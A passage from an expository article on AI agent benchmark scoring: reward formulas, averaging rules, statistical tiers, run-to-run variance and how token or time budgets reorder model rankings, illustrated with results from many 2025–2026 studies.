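Some quantities have a limit that no solution can pass, such as the fastest speed the hardware allows. Cole and colleagues use a different logarithm for several such tasks in OWE-Bench. If p is the share of the gap between baseline and limit that the agent has closed, the reward is

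ln(1 / (1 − p)) / ln 20.

An agent's score rises by 0.23 each time it halves the remaining gap, and reaches 1 when it has closed 95% of the gap. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds as much to the score as going from 0% to 50%.

### Percentiles and medals

A benchmark can also score a run by the share of other results it beats. MLE-bench does this with contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction model. It awards an agent a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants, and the official score records only whether the agent earned a medal.

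Suppose 100 people had competed to speed up the program from the example. Sixty achieved less than a 2× speedup, 90 achieved less than 4×, and all of them achieved less than 8×. The four runs would have percentiles of 60, 90, 100 and 100. If a medal required beating at least 90 entrants, the last three runs would each win one. Percentiles need no units and no reference solution, and most readers already understand them. But they can't distinguish between runs that beat every entrant, and medals also hide the difference between the second run and the last two.

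The choice of pool also affects the ranking. When Dong and colleagues scored agents by percentile among a pool of models, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of agent pairs. A fixed pool of human entrants avoids this. When scoring MLE-bench themselves, Dong and colleagues kept the contest results as anchors but used a continuous scale, with the median entry at 0 and the gold-medal level at 1.

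### Choosing the anchors

In OWE-Bench, each task gives the agent a starting solution, supporting data and 4 to 18 hours to improve it. The tasks cover software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. A separate verifier then runs, simulates or measures the final result on cases the agent has not seen. Cole and colleagues set no pass mark. They score each result on a linear scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the estimated best result, which they call the *ceiling*. Results below the baseline score 0, and results above the ceiling score 1. They estimate the ceilings from five kinds of evidence.

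| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer | 6 | Solve every chess puzzle |
| An engineering bound | 6 | Close 95% of the gap to the estimated speed limit of a GPU program |
| The best known result plus a margin | 4 | Design concrete buildings 0.37% cheaper than the best known designs |
| A model or reference solution of what is attainable | 8 | Run a small Python interpreter with 6.47 times fewer instructions |
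| A target set by the task's authors | 2 | Earn full points for an aircraft's flights |

A score of 50% therefore means different things on different tasks. On the chess task, it means the model solves about half the puzzles, while on a GPU task that uses the logarithmic reward, it means the agent has closed 78% of the gap. Agents may find some ceilings impossible to reach and may exceed others. Cole and colleagues warn that the scores are not percentages of human capability, so the leading average of 54.6% doesn't mean that the best model is about half as good as an engineer.

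The ceilings leave room to improve. Where Cole and colleagues could run existing public tools, the tools scored at most 0.259 against a ceiling of 1. On the aircraft task, one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling.

The baseline needs as much care, because one set too low gives credit for trivial work. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent reconstructs three-dimensional parts from drawings. Copying a model supplied with the task earns a reward of 0.098, so Cole and colleagues set the baseline at that value, and a copy scores zero. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with software settings. One unchanged program ran at 0.29× to 2.12× depending only on how they built and launched it. When they used a baseline with tuned settings, each agent's average score fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

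Measurement noise matters most when the baseline and reference are close together. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues used the fastest program that any agent had produced as each task's reference, which for ICON, a weather and climate program, saved only about 2.1% of the runtime. When they measured the unmodified programs for all 32 tasks, the speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×. An error of 1.7% on ICON would give an unchanged program a linear score of about 0.8. A benchmark can reduce such errors by measuring the baseline and reference again on the machine that runs the agent's solution, as Dong and colleagues recommend.

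### Published code as the reference

Writing a strong reference solution for every task takes a lot of work. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets its reference solutions from published research. Mang and colleagues take the code that accompanied a computer science paper and delete the part that implements the paper's contribution. The rest of the program is unchanged and still calls the missing functions. The agent has five hours to write a replacement, and the deleted code serves as the reference. Because that code already runs in the same program, Mang and colleagues can measure it on the workloads the original paper reported.

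The benchmark has 48 tasks from 13 fields, including databases, cryptography and robotics. All but one of the tasks have a reference of this kind. During a run, the agent can submit patches and get a score on a development set of workloads. It then chooses one patch for the final test, which adds workloads it has not seen.

Each task sets a threshold for every metric, based on the reference's results. In the SVG-EAR task, the agent speeds up a program that generates video. The new version may take at most 0.96 times as long as the reference and must stay close to it on three measures of image quality. One of these, the signal-to-noise ratio, must be within 0.25 decibels of the reference's. A run passes only if it meets every threshold on every workload.

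The benchmark also gives each run a final score from 0 to 100, which combines the metrics. A high value on one metric can make up for a low value on another, so a run can score above the reference and still fail. Another task, KV Compaction, has the agent shrink the data that a language model stores about an article. The score for an article is

(share of questions answered correctly) × (0.75 + 0.25e),

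where e = 0.5 + (log₁₀ r)/6, limited to between 0 and 1, and r is the speed relative to the reference. At the reference's speed the second factor is 0.875, and at ten times that speed it is 0.917. A patch that is ten times as fast but gets 4% fewer answers right would therefore score slightly higher than the reference, despite being less accurate.

Mang and colleagues found that most runs with a higher final score than the reference missed at least one threshold. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the reference on every clip and had better image quality on average, but failed because of its quality on two clips. Some other runs passed with a final score no higher than the reference's. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

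Like other pass/fail scores, a pass here doesn't record the size of the improvement, and the final score can miss drawbacks it wasn't designed to measure. In a task on designing a circuit that orders network packets, Claude Opus 5.5's circuit ranked first on the final score, which doesn't include circuit size. On the largest test, that circuit was also the biggest of the three that passed. Mang and colleagues recommend reporting such drawbacks next to the pass.

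### Combining the tasks

The choice of average used to combine task scores into one number can reverse a benchmark's ranking. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks like the example, each with a baseline of 1× and a reference of 4×. Agent X reaches 4× on all ten. Agent Y reaches 64× on one and makes no improvement on the other nine. Agent Z reaches 64× on nine and fails the tenth, which counts as 1×.

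| Summary | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear score | 1.00 | 2.10 | 18.90 |
| Mean capped score | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean runtime saved | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Mean clipped log-ratio | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 4.0× | 1.5× | 42.2× |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 4.0× | 1.1× | 8.8× |

The linear mean puts Y ahead of X because of one task. The capped mean puts X ahead of Z, although Z is 16 times as fast on nine tasks out of ten. The other four rules all rank Z first and Y last, but the gaps between the agents' scores vary widely from rule to rule.

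The same effect occurs in real benchmarks. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, one algorithm appeared far better than the rest on average, entirely because of its score in the game Zaxxon. On ALE-Bench, scores in a single contest span four orders of magnitude. Dong and colleagues found that the top 5% of tasks, two of the 40, contributed 79% of the total under linear scoring and 11% under the log-ratio.

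Many Atari researchers switched to the median, which ignores outliers but discards information about most games. *The Reactor* (2017) points out that an agent with 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a very hard game, gets the same median as an agent with none, because both results are below the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that developers can also raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the few games near it, even if the algorithm's mean remains poor. A chart showing the share of tasks on which an agent reaches each score avoids both problems, though it doesn't produce a single ranking.

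The harmonic mean has the opposite bias from the linear mean. For speeds v₁ to vₙ it is

n / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ).

Agent Z's failed task adds 1 to the sum in the denominator of the harmonic mean, while each 64× result adds 1/64. Z's harmonic mean therefore could not exceed 10×, even if Z made the other nine programs infinitely fast.

This is reasonable when all ten programs originally take the same time and a user runs them one after another, because the harmonic mean is then the speedup of the whole job. Liu and colleagues show that it also equals 1 / (1 − mean runtime saved), so it ranks agents in the same order as their own score.

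The harmonic mean is much harder to justify when each speed is compared with a reference, because a failure then lowers the score most on the tasks where the reference is fastest. SWE-fficiency's official score is calculated this way, and Dong and colleagues found that failed tasks dominate it. Liu and colleagues tried the same method on 12 agents from an earlier version of Accelerate Bench, using the fastest program from any agent as the reference for each task. Kimi K3 failed a task where the reference was 89 times as fast as the baseline, and that task made up about 59% of the sum in the denominator of its score. The table shows the effect on five of the agents.

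| Agent | Mean runtime saved | Harmonic mean relative to the fastest program | Mean log-ratio relative to the fastest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.3% | 0.790 | 67.3% |
| Hy4-Preview | 36.5% | 0.806 | 60.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.3% | 0.560 | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 0.211 | 27.6% |
| Hy3 | 9.8% | 0.394 | 12.3% |

Kimi K3 saves about twice as much runtime as Hy3 on average, but under the harmonic mean it falls to last place and Hy4-Preview overtakes GPT-6 Astra.

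Changing the reference can't change a ranking based on the geometric mean of speeds, because dividing every agent's speed on a task by the same reference divides all their geometric means by the same number. However, tasks with large possible speedups still get more weight. When Liu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the speeds, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, two of the 32 tasks supplied 38% of the total score, compared with 22% when the score was runtime saved.

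The log-ratio corrects this by dividing each logarithm by the reference solution's, so that matching the reference earns the same score on every task. But it also gives extra weight to improvements on tasks where the reference gained little. Choosing any formula means deciding how much a large gain on one task is worth compared with a small gain on another.

The choice of scoring rule matters less when agents differ clearly across many tasks. Liu and colleagues scored the same runs by runtime saved, by the plain logarithm and by five versions of the logarithm with different caps. GPT-6 Astra came first under every rule except the plain logarithm, under which Hy4-Preview came first. All other ranking changes involved agents whose original scores were within two points of each other.

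Averages within a task also need care, because they can hide a slowdown. If a program becomes 1,000 times as fast on one workload but slows to 0.75 times its original speed on another, the harmonic mean of the two speedups is still about 1.5. A designer who wants to rule out slowdowns has to check each workload separately, as FrontierCS 2 does.

### Rules for choosing a form

For runtimes, costs and other positive quantities, the clipped log-ratio with an ordinary mean over tasks is a good default. The linear score with the same floor and clip suits accuracy and similar metrics. If a task has a known best answer, capping the score at that answer discards no information, and a score based on the remaining gap can still distinguish agents close to it. The runtime-saved score needs only a baseline, so it can be used when there is no credible reference. Percentiles work well for contests with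 many human entrants until agents start to beat all of them.

As with partial credit for steps, a benchmark whose solutions must meet several requirements should also report the share of runs that meet them all.

Even a good formula can fail to distinguish between runs if the reference is weak. If the reference in the example were only 1.1× as fast as the baseline, the clip would take effect at 1.1³, or 1.33×, and all four runs would score 3. Dong and colleagues therefore leave out tasks with weak references. For SWE-fficiency, they kept the 430 of 498 tasks whose expert speedup was at least 1.2×. With a 1.2× reference, the clip still takes effect at 1.73×, so a benchmark for agents that often double a program's speed needs stronger references.

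If many runs reach the clip, the designer should replace the reference instead of raising the clip. Suppose a better programmer finds a 16× solution for the example task. The log-ratios of the four runs fall from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5. Their order on this task stays the same, but the task now has half its former weight in the average, so the overall ranking of the agents may change. The designer then has to recalculate every earlier score with the new reference, which requires the original measurements.

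## When graded scores separate models that pass/fail scores tie

A graded score takes more work to design than a pass/fail score, and the work is worthwhile only if the graded score separates agents that tie under pass/fail scoring. In November 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether it does on eight benchmarks by scoring the same released runs under several rules.

### Sorting agents into tiers

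Dong and colleagues judged each rule by how many *tiers* it produced. A tier is a group of agents whose scores differ by no more than chance would explain. A rule that sorts the top ten agents into three tiers gives more information than one that puts them all in one.

When all agents attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare two of them task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that only agent A passes, and c the number that only agent B passes. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to decide which agent is better. If the two are equally able, each of the other b + c tasks is equally likely to favour either one, so the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). It is significant at the 5% level when, roughly,

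|b − c| > 1.96 √(b + c).

If two agents disagree on 61 of 500 tasks, one of them has to lead by more than 15 tasks, or about 3 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

Comparing ten agents with one another means testing 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences, so a careful tester sets a stricter threshold. This correction can greatly change how agents are grouped. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) went down the ranking of the thirty best entries on SWE-bench Verified and started a new tier whenever an entry differed significantly from the top entry in the current tier. They got three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries without correcting for the number of comparisons, and two tiers of 19 and 11 with the correction. Tier boundaries are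 therefore partly a matter of convention, and agents in the same tier are not necessarily equally good.

### Why the top ten tie on SWE-bench Verified

The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified score within 3.6 points of each other, and Dong and colleagues found that they form a single tier. The benchmark still leaves room for improvement, since the two leaders each fail 104 of its 500 tasks. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, all ten agents pass 285 tasks and all ten fail 51. On the remaining 164, some agents pass and others fail.

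The agents tie because their wins over each other almost cancel out. Between agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty, the median number of tasks that one passes and the other fails is 61, but the median difference in total passes is one. For example, agent A might pass 31 tasks that B fails, while B passes 30 that A fails. With one pass or fail per task, a small real advantage is hard to distinguish from luck, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differs significantly.

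Adding more tasks of the same kind would be a slow remedy. Multiplying the number of tasks by k multiplies both b − c and b + c by about k, so the difference becomes significant when

k = 1.96² (b + c) / (b − c)².

For a pair with 54 disagreements and a difference of two passes, k is 52, which means about 26,000 tasks. This is also the median for the leading pairs that don't tie exactly.

Removing the tasks that all the leaders pass or fail doesn't help either. When Liu, Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly, because the removed tasks had never affected the significance test. A wider spread of scores, whether graded or pass/fail, is therefore not evidence of better separation.

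Errors in the tests are also larger than the differences between agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for every task. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran, then generated faulty patches that still passed and wrote further tests to catch them. In one task, the fix has to convert a password to text, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

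Dong and colleagues report that the stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing patches. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the top five agents started within 2.4 points of one another. Each lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, and the leader fell to fifth place. However, the new order may be no more reliable than the old one. Dong and colleagues found that deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes reorders neighbouring agents at least as much as the stricter tests do.

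The stricter tests also have errors. Yu and colleagues inspected them, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch, and corrected those tests. Dong and colleagues could only estimate by simulation how many good patches the final tests still reject.

### Variation between identical runs

Leaderboard entries usually rest on one run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the score changes when the run is repeated. They ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setup ten times at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). The highest and lowest of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

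Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence slightly differently. In one run, it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

If a single agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten of those scores will typically span about 4.6 points. First and tenth place on the leaderboard are only 3.6 points apart. The comparison is rough because Bjarnason and colleagues tested weaker agents and the top ten are not a random sample. Even so, the gap on the leaderboard could easily arise by chance.

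The number of full benchmark runs each agent needs depends on the standard deviation σ between runs and the difference δ that the tester wants to detect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty, because a different set of tasks might have favoured a different agent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Even with the repeats, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs could not be separated. With P problems and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

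(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / P,

where σ_b² is the variance between problems and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra problems reduce both. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the best number of runs per problem is

R = √( μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g) ).

If the two variances are equal and a new problem costs 25 times as much as a run, the best choice is to run each problem five times. If new problems cost nothing, a tester should run each problem once and use the whole budget to cover more problems.

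### ALE-Bench under four scoring rules

The clearest gain from graded scoring came on ALE-Bench, the set of 40 programming contests. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) converts a program's rank among the human entrants into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500. Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten models into tiers under four rules.

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten |
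|---|---|
| Contest score | 3 |
| Pass if the result beats the median human | 1 |
| Partial credit, capped at the reference | 1 |
| Graded credit that continues above the reference | 3 |

Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and the pass mark gives them all the same score. Partial credit for results below the median did not add a tier, while credit for results above it restored all three tiers. The missing information was therefore in how far runs exceeded the median. The contest score and the uncapped graded score measure the same programs, so their agreement is not independent evidence. But the capped score shows that a score can have many possible values and still fail to separate the leading models.

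A very low pass mark can even reverse an obvious ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page records only whether the contest judge accepted each program. By that measure, 24 models score 95% or more, and o4-mini (98%) beats both o3 (94.5%) and the much newer Claude Fable 5 (96%). But when Imajuku and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem, o3 did better than o4-mini, with an average performance score of 1,044 compared with 841.

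### What a higher pass mark changes

The usual response to a tie at the top is to raise the pass mark. The table shows the effect of this in Imajuku and colleagues' results. It gives the share of contests in which each model's performance reached each of three possible pass marks.

| Entrant | Average performance | 400 or more | 1,600 or more | 2,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 585 | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
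| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 833 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 1,044 | 97.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Human average | 1,260 | 95.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |

A pass mark of 400 separates GPT-4o from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but puts o3 slightly ahead of the human average. At 1,600, people are clearly ahead, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tie at zero. At 2,000, all three models tie. Each pass mark separates only entrants whose results often fall close to it.

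When Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark to the contest winner's result, 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. Such a high pass mark leaves room for future models to improve but hides most of the earlier progress. A graded score can cover the whole range on the same tasks. The evidence that moving the pass mark changes which models a pass/fail score can separate comes mainly from ALE-Bench, where Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the models' dates. They found a weaker effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark on speeding up numerical programs, and none on MLE-bench.

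Switching to harder tasks with the same kind of scoring also helps only temporarily. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The harder benchmark's tests were no better, either. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

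### Where graded credit did not help

On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests with a medal threshold, the graded score separated the top ten models into one fewer tier than medals did. The medal threshold was not saturated, so it had hidden few differences between models that a graded score could recover.

A simple model shows why the position of the pass mark matters so much. Suppose that an agent's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a share p of them passes. If the agent improves by a small amount δ, its average result rises by δ and its pass rate rises by φδ, where φ is the height of the curve at the pass mark. After n runs, the standard error is 1/√n for the average and √(p(1 − p)/n) for the pass rate. To detect the same improvement, a pass/fail score therefore needs

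p(1 − p) / φ²

times as many runs as a graded score. The factor is 1.6 when half of the results pass, 2.9 when 90% pass and 14 when 99% pass. Grading thus saves many runs near a floor or ceiling but few in the middle. Even that small saving can disappear if the measurements contain outliers or if the reference solutions are weak.

Partial credit did not improve separation on METR's tasks either, perhaps because their difficulty ladder already gives most agents some tasks they pass about half the time. Partial credit also left the order of agents almost unchanged on the three benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues re-scored.

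SWE-fficiency's official score did not help separate the models, even though it is graded and has no upper limit. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) chose it to leave room for agents that surpass human experts. It is the harmonic mean of the agent's speedups relative to the expert's. Failed tasks dominate this kind of average (see the previous section). An agent that breaks the program gets the score of an unchanged program, which is 1 divided by the expert's speedup, with a minimum of 0.001.

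Suppose that agent P exactly matches the expert on all 498 tasks and scores 1. Agent Q is twice as fast as the expert on 493 tasks but fails five on which the expert achieved a 100× speedup. Its score is

498 / (493/2 + 5 × 100) = 0.67.

Under SWE-fficiency's official formula, five failures outweigh 493 large improvements, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can decide the ranking. Dong and colleagues' clipped log-ratio, averaged in the ordinary way, split the top ten models into at least as many tiers as the pass mark did. The official formula hid much of the useful information in the measurements.

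Ma and colleagues found that their scores changed by less than 0.5% between measurements, and concluded that the differences in ranking reflect real gaps in capability. But the 0.5% figure only shows that they can time a patch consistently. Each agent attempted each task once, and a second attempt might have produced a faster patch or a broken one.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show how large this second kind of variation can be. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result by AUC on a million flights the agents had not seen. They tested six agents, built from three scaffolds with two models each, and ran each agent 52 times. Among runs that obeyed the data rules, the median agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the six agents' average scores spanned only 0.0095. Comparing two agents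 on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

This experiment used a single task, and much of the variation would average out over a large benchmark. Liu and colleagues' Accelerate Bench is an intermediate case, with 32 tasks. Correctness hardly separates its agents. Kimi K3, for example, is correct on 28 tasks but has a higher speed-based score (42.5%) than GPT-6.1 Terra (37.9%), which is correct on all 32.

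The speed-based score clearly separates the two leaders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, from most of the other agents. Below them, no two agents with adjacent ranks differ significantly. Scores varied across repeated runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, so gaps of a few points between single runs mean little. Graded scoring here splits a large tie into broad groups but doesn't give every agent a reliable rank.

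### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Most released runs contain only a pass/fail verdict, so nobody can re-score them in more detail. Dong and colleagues therefore made new runs on Terminal-Bench. They ran four models three times on each of 13 tasks, for 156 runs, and recorded the quantity that the tests normally discard after comparing it with a threshold. This took one or two extra lines of code per task. They also re-measured the baseline and reference solutions on the same machine.

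Models that tied on pass/fail scores differed more than tenfold on the recorded quantity. In a task like query-optimize, a tenfold difference would mean that one model's query barely meets the time limit and another's takes a tenth as long. Someone who runs the query once a day may care only whether it meets the limit, but the extra speed will matter to someone who runs it a million times.

The re-run is stronger evidence that the pass/fail tests discard large differences than that graded scoring can rank these models. With only three runs per task, the separation between the tied models across all 13 tasks was borderline. On four of the tasks, so many runs reached the maximum score that Dong and colleagues judged the reference too weak and replaced it. The method also works only for the 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks that measure such a quantity. The other 71 would need checkpoints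 or have to be replaced with new tasks.

### Is the missing information below or above the reference?

Before redesigning a benchmark, a tester can find out which kind of credit it needs. Let s be a run's score on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the reference is 1. Any such score splits into two parts:

s = min(s, 1) + max(s − 1, 0).

The first part is credit up to the reference, and the second is credit beyond it. Averages can be split the same way, which shows where the gap between two agents comes from. In this example, three agents attempt four tasks, and each matches or beats the reference on three of the tasks.

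| Agent | Scores on the four tasks | Pass rate | Average up to the reference | Average beyond it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 1, 1.5, 2 | 75% | 0.850 | 0.375 | 1.225 |
| B | 0.4, 1, 1, 1.1 | 75% | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 | 75% | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

Models A, B and C tie on passes. Partial credit for failed runs is enough to separate C from B, because their scores differ only below the reference, but it would leave A and B tied, because their scores differ only above it.

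On a real benchmark, the tester should re-score all the runs twice, once with credit capped at the reference and once without the cap, then apply the same tier test to both sets of scores and to the pass/fail scores. If the capped scores separate the models into more tiers than pass/fail does, then checkpoints or other partial credit will help. If only the uncapped scores do, as on ALE-Bench, the benchmark needs to score a measured quantity and give credit for results better than the reference.

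Partial credit can narrow the gaps between average scores while adding information, so it is important to compare tiers instead. In Wang and colleagues' research tasks, agents' test pass rates were 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than their task completion rates. The difference was generally larger for weaker agents, so partial credit moved them closer to the leaders. The tiers could still become clearer if the scores also became less noisy.

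If neither version adds tiers, a different formula is unlikely to help. The agents may be equally good at these tasks, or the variation between runs may be too large to tell them apart. Running each agent a few more times will show how large that variation is and whether more runs could separate the agents at a reasonable cost. If not, the benchmark needs different tasks.

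## Fixing how much time and compute an agent may use

If no agent passes a task, the task may be too hard or faulty, or the runs may have ended too early. Testers give each run a *budget*, a limit on the tokens, money or time the agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study, reports that no model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step cyber range. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could have concluded that the range was too hard for current agents.

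### How token limits change time horizons

AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its shorter cyber tasks at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. Raising the limit increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one other recent model. Among models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the lower limit, they would double every two and a half months at the higher one.

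The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI.

Token limits matter so much because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI looked at the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed rose with the time a human needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a one-hour task takes about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. But the token limit wasn't the only thing stopping agents on long tasks. If it had been, a limit 20 times as high would have let them do tasks at least 20 times as long, and the horizons rose only six- or sevenfold.

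Newer models gained more from the higher limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined why on six benchmarks. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. So newer models improved mainly in their ability to do harder tasks when they have enough tokens. Older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and extra tokens are wasted on a run that has already gone wrong.

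The pattern has exceptions. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

AISI had deliberately used the 2.5-million limit in its regular tracking. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Lowering the budget is thus an easy way to bring scores down when they are near a benchmark's maximum. But the benchmark then measures what agents can do within a small budget, which may not be what its designer wanted to measure.

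### Where a larger budget helps

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks with higher limits than usual. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
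| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain looks small only because the usual limit was already close to the new one. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the limit 625-fold added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

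These gains are also larger than many users would see, because agents could submit up to 999 answers per run and needed only one to be correct. In half the runs, they also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

### Two agents that swap places

Cole and colleagues tested how time limits affect scores on OWE-Bench, their set of long engineering tasks. They ran six models with 1/128 of each task's full time limit, then doubled the time repeatedly until they reached the full limit. They told the agents how long they had. Every model scored higher with each doubling, but the models' ranking changed. The table shows the results for two of the models.

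| Share of the full limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Fable's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1% | 2.9% | −5.2 |
| 1/32 | 14.7% | 9.0% | −5.7 |
| 1/8 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −5.5 |
| 1/4 | 32.3% | 34.1% | +1.8 |
| 1/2 | 38.6% | 43.5% | +4.9 |
| Full | 44.2% | 54.6% | +10.4 |

Astra scores higher at an eighth of the full time limit, the two are about level at a quarter, and Fable scores higher at the full limit. Astra works until time runs out at nearly every limit, which helps when time is short. Fable stops after 82–88% of its time but gains more from long runs. Raising the limit from half to full added 11.1 points to Fable's score and 5.6 to Astra's.

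The models' ranking also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. Astra scores highest at every token count its runs reach, and Fable beats it only by using more tokens than Astra ever does. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt.

A time limit can change a score even if no run reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus 5.5 reads its deadline early and paces its work to fit. GLM-5.3 doesn't pace itself this way. On the aircraft task, it worked for the same time and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

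Estimating a four-hour score from the halfway point of an eight-hour run is therefore risky. The two scores match only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later (METR, 2026).

### Re-scoring finished runs at each cost cap

Running agents separately at every budget is expensive, so Mang and colleagues re-scored the runs they already had on FrontierCS 2. For a cap of B dollars, a run that cost B or less keeps its result, and a run that cost more counts as having submitted nothing. They then estimated each agent's ability at that cap with an item response model, keeping the task difficulties fixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest caps and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest.

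This method penalises agents that keep working after they have found a good solution. If an agent writes a winning patch for $5 and spends another $15 trying to improve it, the run gets no credit at any cap below $20. Mang and colleagues don't credit the earlier patch because only the final one gets the full evaluation, and scores on the development tests often drop to zero and recover during a run.

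The resulting curve shows what each agent had finished after spending a given amount. An agent that knew about a $5 cap might have stopped sooner and done better. DeepSeek's lead is also uncertain because its recorded costs are lower bounds.

### A curve for average progress

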